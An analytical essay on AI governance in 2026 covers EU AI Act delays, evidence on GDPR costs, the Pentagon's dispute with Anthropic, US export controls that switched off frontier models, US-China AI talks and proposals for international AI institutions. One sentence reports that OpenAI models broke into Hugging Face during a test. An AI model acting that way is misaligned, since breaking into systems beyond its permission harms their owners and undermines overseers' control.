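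The postponement mainly helps ordinary businesses that make or use high-risk software. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a guide for companies by the law firm White & Case, lists several other concessions. Smaller firms get simpler paperwork and lower penalties. Software that only assists a user or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a "safety component" if its failure would endanger nobody. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

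Other changes made the law stricter. The AI Office gained authority over some products that developers build on their own models, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The ban on sexual images followed an outcry earlier in 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. But 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

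One reason for the delay, largely unrelated to Vance or Teare, was that nobody had finished writing the official technical standards that companies can follow to show that a high-risk system is lawful. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) recounts in its latest update that the bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Without the postponement, a maker of recruitment software would have had to meet legal duties in August 2026 with no agreed way of showing that it had. Critics of European regulation have a strong case here, as much against incompetence as against strictness.

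But they didn't get much deregulation from the Omnibus. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". White & Case's lawyers, who have no obvious objection to the Act, also tell clients that the extension doesn't materially reduce the work.

### Regulation, divided markets or too little money?

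Europe fell behind in software and internet services, and failed to produce its own Google, long before the AI Act became law in 2024. The Act's most expensive duties still don't apply. The Act therefore can't have caused that earlier lag, which rules out the simplest form of Teare's argument, though preparing for it may have distracted some founders, as Andrulis warned.

Older laws could explain more of Europe's lag. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Economists have compared firms that had to obey it with similar firms that didn't, before and after that date. Europe's markets were about as divided and its investors about as cautious in 2019 as in 2017, so a sudden difference between the two groups of firms is probably due to the law.

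Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used this method and found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to comparable American ones, and estimated that the law had made data about 20% more expensive. In a similar study in 2022, Frey, Chinchih Chen and Giorgio Presidente reported that profits had fallen by 8% on average at companies exposed to the GDPR, while large technology companies were hardly affected. Both findings support the argument about big companies and their smaller rivals that Keen and Teare passed over. Frey's answer to Keen also carries some extra weight because he has measured what regulation costs and still thinks the divided market is the bigger problem.

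Neither study estimates the value of the privacy that Europeans gained. The GDPR also covers almost every business that holds personal data, whereas the EU AI Act's stricter duties apply to far fewer. The Act's costs could be lower overall but still heavy for a small company selling recruitment software.

An 8% fall in profits is a serious cost, but it is small compared with the gap in investment. According to the AI Index, private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $4.5 billion into British ones, or about five times as much per person in the United States. Britain had left the EU by then and has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain kept the GDPR and its companies must follow the Act when they sell in the EU. Still, if AI law were the main obstacle, Britain should have come closer to the United States, since it escaped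 most of the Act's burden at home.

Figures on capital fit Thornhill's account better. Draghi's report put the EU's share of the world's venture capital fundraising at 5%, against 52% for the United States and 40% for China. Part of this shortage may result from the other problems, though, because people have less reason to invest in a company with a small home market and high legal costs. A government fund that only added money would leave those problems in place.

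The usual figure for the divided market Frey describes comes from the International Monetary Fund, which estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of 110% on services and 44% on goods. The economists inferred this from how much less Europeans trade across borders than within their own countries. Some of that gap exists because a Portuguese customer, for example, wants to speak to someone in Portuguese, which EU law will not change. The 110% is therefore better read as the most that a single market could remove.

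National rules are also regulation, so Teare and Frey are partly complaining about the same thing. But Teare wants Brussels to regulate less, while Frey's single market would require it to overrule national governments more often. The EU AI Act does this to some extent by setting one law for 27 countries. If the EU repealed it, companies could face different AI laws in different countries, much like the state laws that Republicans in Congress have been trying to block.

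No study measures how much regulation, fragmentation and capital each contribute to Europe's lag. On the available evidence, Frey and Thornhill better explain its size. Teare is right that regulation has a cost, though Frey's study suggests that the large technology companies avoid most of it. Economists will be able to test the effect of regulation more directly from December 2027, when duties for hiring and lending software are due to start in the EU but will not apply to British firms that sell only in Britain.

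## Who should govern frontier AI

The EU AI Act applies to American developers only when they offer their models in Europe. Keen has heard three answers to who should control them elsewhere. Jack Watling thinks national governments already have the power to do so. Jason Pack, a podcaster and foreign-policy analyst, wants democracies to set up a treaty body. Keith Teare wants companies and politicians to agree on goals in an institute modelled on ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names.

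### Watling and the oligarchs

Watling supports his claim that Washington could break Anthropic and OpenAI "in an instant" by comparing them with Russia's oligarchs. In the notes on ivy.fm, he adds that the oligarchs had valuable resources as well as money, yet the state still absorbed them very quickly.

The Russian state took years to subdue the oligarchs. In the mid-1990s they bought some of the country's best oil and metal companies for a fraction of their value and helped pay for Boris Yeltsin's re-election. Vladimir Putin subdued them only after he became president in 2000. His government arrested the richest, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003 and took the main part of his oil company over a tax bill the next year. The oligarchs were no poorer by then, but they faced a different government. If AI companies are comparable to the oligarchs, their weakness against the state depends a good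 deal on who is president.

Watling also answered a narrower question than the one Keen asked, which was whether the companies could outrank countries like Brazil. A company can be subject to Washington's power and still be more powerful than Brazil, which has no comparable power over it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Watling's claim had already been tested once. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, on condition that nobody used it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger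 to national security, or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the conditions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Agencies began cutting off access the same day. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that a lasting ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

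Lin suspended these measures on 26 March, so nobody knows what effect they would have had over a full year. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion by June, so the government had hurt the company but had not come close to ruining it.

The courts have since split. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used both of the powers Congress has given the Pentagon to exclude a risky supplier. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

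On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the defence secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

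The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any rival model, so only "trust" set Anthropic apart. At the appeals court's hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that unpredictability and distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin is more persuasive about the motive, since the Pentagon had used Claude under similar conditions for two years and praised it. Katsas has a point that judges are badly placed to choose a military's suppliers during a war.

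For now the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of the contracts that the second law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Watling's comparison omits that Khodorkovsky had no court like Lin's to turn to.

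### Ninety minutes to comply

Keen published the Watling interview on 13 June. Much better evidence for "in an instant" had arrived the day before.

After a promise of restraint, Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets them. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The pre-release assessment is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, although the show notes for Keen and Teare's next episode describe it as a requirement. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify by testing how well they can hack, so a model that was good only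 at designing biological viruses would not count.

Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that it had let the government test the model first and had received approval to release it. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Fable 5 or a more powerful related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026). It had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody, as S&P Global reports.

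On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. Summing up the week, Keen wrote that both companies now needed the government to approve their customers, under an arrangement that was "supposedly" voluntary. However, Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, says OpenAI acted at the administration's request, while Anthropic was under a legal order.

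The department dropped the licence requirement after about two and a half weeks of talks. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, says his officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" is an odd word to use less than a month after an order that promised no licensing. The department's authority to impose the requirement is also doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented because officials applied it to people merely using a model.

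The permanent arrangements are still unclear. An official said in August that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether a company could share those models with other governments. He calls the framework a de facto licensing system.

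Watling was right that the government can act quickly. It stopped two of the world's most advanced models in an afternoon, before any judge had time to intervene. But it then negotiated to get them back on the market, because it wants American companies to lead in AI and wants to use their models itself. Its power over these companies is strong, but using it works against those goals. Watling was also describing who has power, and what happened to Anthropic is a weak argument for Washington having it on these terms. A government that can shut down a model because it is dangerous can also do so because the company that made it has offended officials. Ferguson's tyrant test is meant to address that problem, and a secret framework does badly on it.

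### Did the companies ask for it?

Teare thinks the companies have themselves to blame. Keen's notes to *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!* summarise his view that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spent more than a year raising false alarms about their own technology. He thinks they wanted the government involved because regulation would protect them from competitors, and that the government is now behaving as if it owns the whole product.

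The suspicion is reasonable, and Vance had voiced a similar one in Paris. Some evidence supports it. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models because, he said, the technology could cause serious harm. He added that the rules shouldn't burden smaller companies. But in May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Teare's charge therefore fits Altman's position in 2023 better than his position in the year Teare was complaining about.

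Amodei has been more consistent. He argued in 2025 that AI was improving too fast for Congress to block state laws for ten years, and he called for a national rule requiring developers to publish how they test for dangers. Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53. That law does little to protect Anthropic from start-ups, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic but not start-ups.

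Teare's charge of "crying wolf" also implies that the danger wasn't real. Anthropic had given up sales by holding Mythos back from wide release because of what it could do to computer systems. A cynic could reply that the warning was excellent advertising. But a month after Teare made the charge, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which he discussed on the show.

### Pack's "NATO for AI"

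Pack hosts a geopolitics podcast called Disorder and is an associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), where Watling works. Pack believes nearly the opposite about the companies. He and Keen discussed AI on Disorder in the summer of 2025, and Keen also released the conversation on his own show. According to Keen, Pack fears a world where private technology giants have more power than governments, much as Schaake fears companies taking over the functions of the state. In America, at least, events in June 2026 went against that prediction.

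Pack proposes what he calls a "NATO for AI". According to RUSI's *Can Big Global Government Actually Regulate AI?*, democracies would sign a treaty and coordinate AI development, data storage and energy infrastructure. Including the last two makes sense because training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and the power to run them, which allies could plan together. Pack argues that without such a treaty, democracies will lose control to authoritarian regimes or unaccountable companies.

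Neither set of notes covers what members of an AI alliance would owe each other. NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and an AI alliance would need some promise of its own. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order cut off British and Japanese users along with Chinese ones, so allies might want Washington to promise not to cut them off again.

It is harder to see why Washington would give it. By Pack's own estimate, the US economy is only 1.8 times the size of Europe's but has five or six times the influence, and Europe hardly matters in AI. The influence figure can't be much more than a guess, though few would dispute that the US has more. Europe does have something to trade, because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But most of those chips come from Taiwan, which the United States and nearly all of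 Europe don't recognise as a state. Pack's alliance would need Taiwan's factories, and Beijing would see Taiwan signing a treaty as a provocation.

The largest omission from Pack's proposed alliance of democracies is an arms control agreement with China. The alliance could deny Chinese companies chips, but it would have no say in how they test a dangerous model or whether they release it. NATO similarly deterred the Soviet Union, but the limits on nuclear missiles came from treaties between Washington and Moscow.

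According to the notes, Pack and Keen both thought only a catastrophe would persuade people that they need government. That now looks too gloomy. The hacking abilities of a few models were enough to get an administration to act, even though its vice-president had gone to Paris to celebrate AI's opportunities. But it responded with its own controls and didn't propose a treaty.

### Washington and Beijing talk anyway

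The missing half of Pack's plan began on a small scale in 2026. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that officials had held the first round by late September, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public.

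At a summit in Washington that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel places no limit on what either side may build, but it could be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, a quick message might persuade the victim that the break-in was an accident and not an attack.

The two governments even described the deal differently. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The Chinese statement, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

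Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected worldwide rules. These can both be true, because a president may accept an agreement with one rival but refuse to be bound by global rules. But the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China just before the meeting. Brookings had listed chip controls among the issues the talks would need to settle, along with open-source models and how to bring in other countries.

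The talks include the one country that Pack leaves out, but almost none of the countries he would include. That is the better choice for preventing an accident between the two leading AI powers, but it offers Japan or Germany only the hope that both powers will be sensible.

### Teare's ICANN for AI

On 6 June, four days after Trump signed the executive order, Teare proposed an institute like ICANN where AI companies and politicians would meet and agree on what AI should be for. Keen objected that the proposed members agree on little and that new political parties are needed instead. Nobody would have to obey the institute, whereas a party can at least win an election and pass a law.

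A week later Teare had a partial answer. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a public fund that would own half of every fast-growing AI company, and the right-wing investor David Sacks had said the fund should own 75%. Teare took this as a sign that labels like left and right were no longer much help. He may be right, but people who agree on who should profit from AI may still disagree about which models are too dangerous to release.

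ICANN works even though its members disagree about a great deal. It manages the root zone, the single master list of more than 1,400 web address endings, such as .com and .fr. When someone types an address, their computer relies on this list to find the servers that handle its ending. ICANN also has contracts with the companies that run endings like .com and accredits many of the firms that sell names to the public, so it can cut off a business that breaks its rules.

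No law makes the whole world use this list. In January 1998, months before ICANN existed, the computer scientist Jon Postel asked the operators of the internet's root servers to take the list from his machine instead of the US government's contractor. Eight of the twelve did so, until a White House adviser made Postel reverse it. The system holds together because everybody gains from having one list. With two lists, the same address could lead to different places, and a country that left would mostly cut itself off.

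AI companies have no such reason to stay together. A developer that ignored a limit the others had accepted would still have a working model and might win their customers.

ICANN also survives by avoiding the kind of question Teare wants his institute to settle. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate what people put on the internet. It refused when Ukraine asked it to remove Russia's .ru from the list after the 2022 invasion. Ukraine and Russia can both rely on ICANN because they only have to agree on a list. Even that can be hard. Amazon waited about seven years for .amazon, which Brazil, Peru and their neighbours opposed, before ICANN ruled for the company in 2019. An institute that had to agree on the purpose of AI would be much slower, and on that point Keen's objection is difficult to answer.

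The closest thing in AI to the root zone is the server that a model runs on. Fable 5 disappeared worldwide in June because customers reach it through computers that Anthropic controls. A column in the Oman Observer, *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict*, warns other countries that if their economies come to depend on American models, Washington will control the "on-off switch". But the switch doesn't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once thousands of people have copies, neither the developer nor its government can recall them. China has been courting other countries with these models.

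Chips are another possible point of control, since few companies can make the best ones. A government that restricts them can slow a rival's next model, but it can't take back the chips the rival already has or easily see what they are being used for. ICANN, by contrast, can change an entry in the root zone, and the change will reach the whole internet within days.

ICANN, Teare's model, also had a government behind it for most of its history. The US Commerce Department gave ICANN its job in 1998 and kept the final say over changes to the root zone until 2016, by which time ICANN had an 18-year record. In June 2026 the same department found that it could switch frontier models off, and it has shown no sign of wanting to hand that power to an institute.
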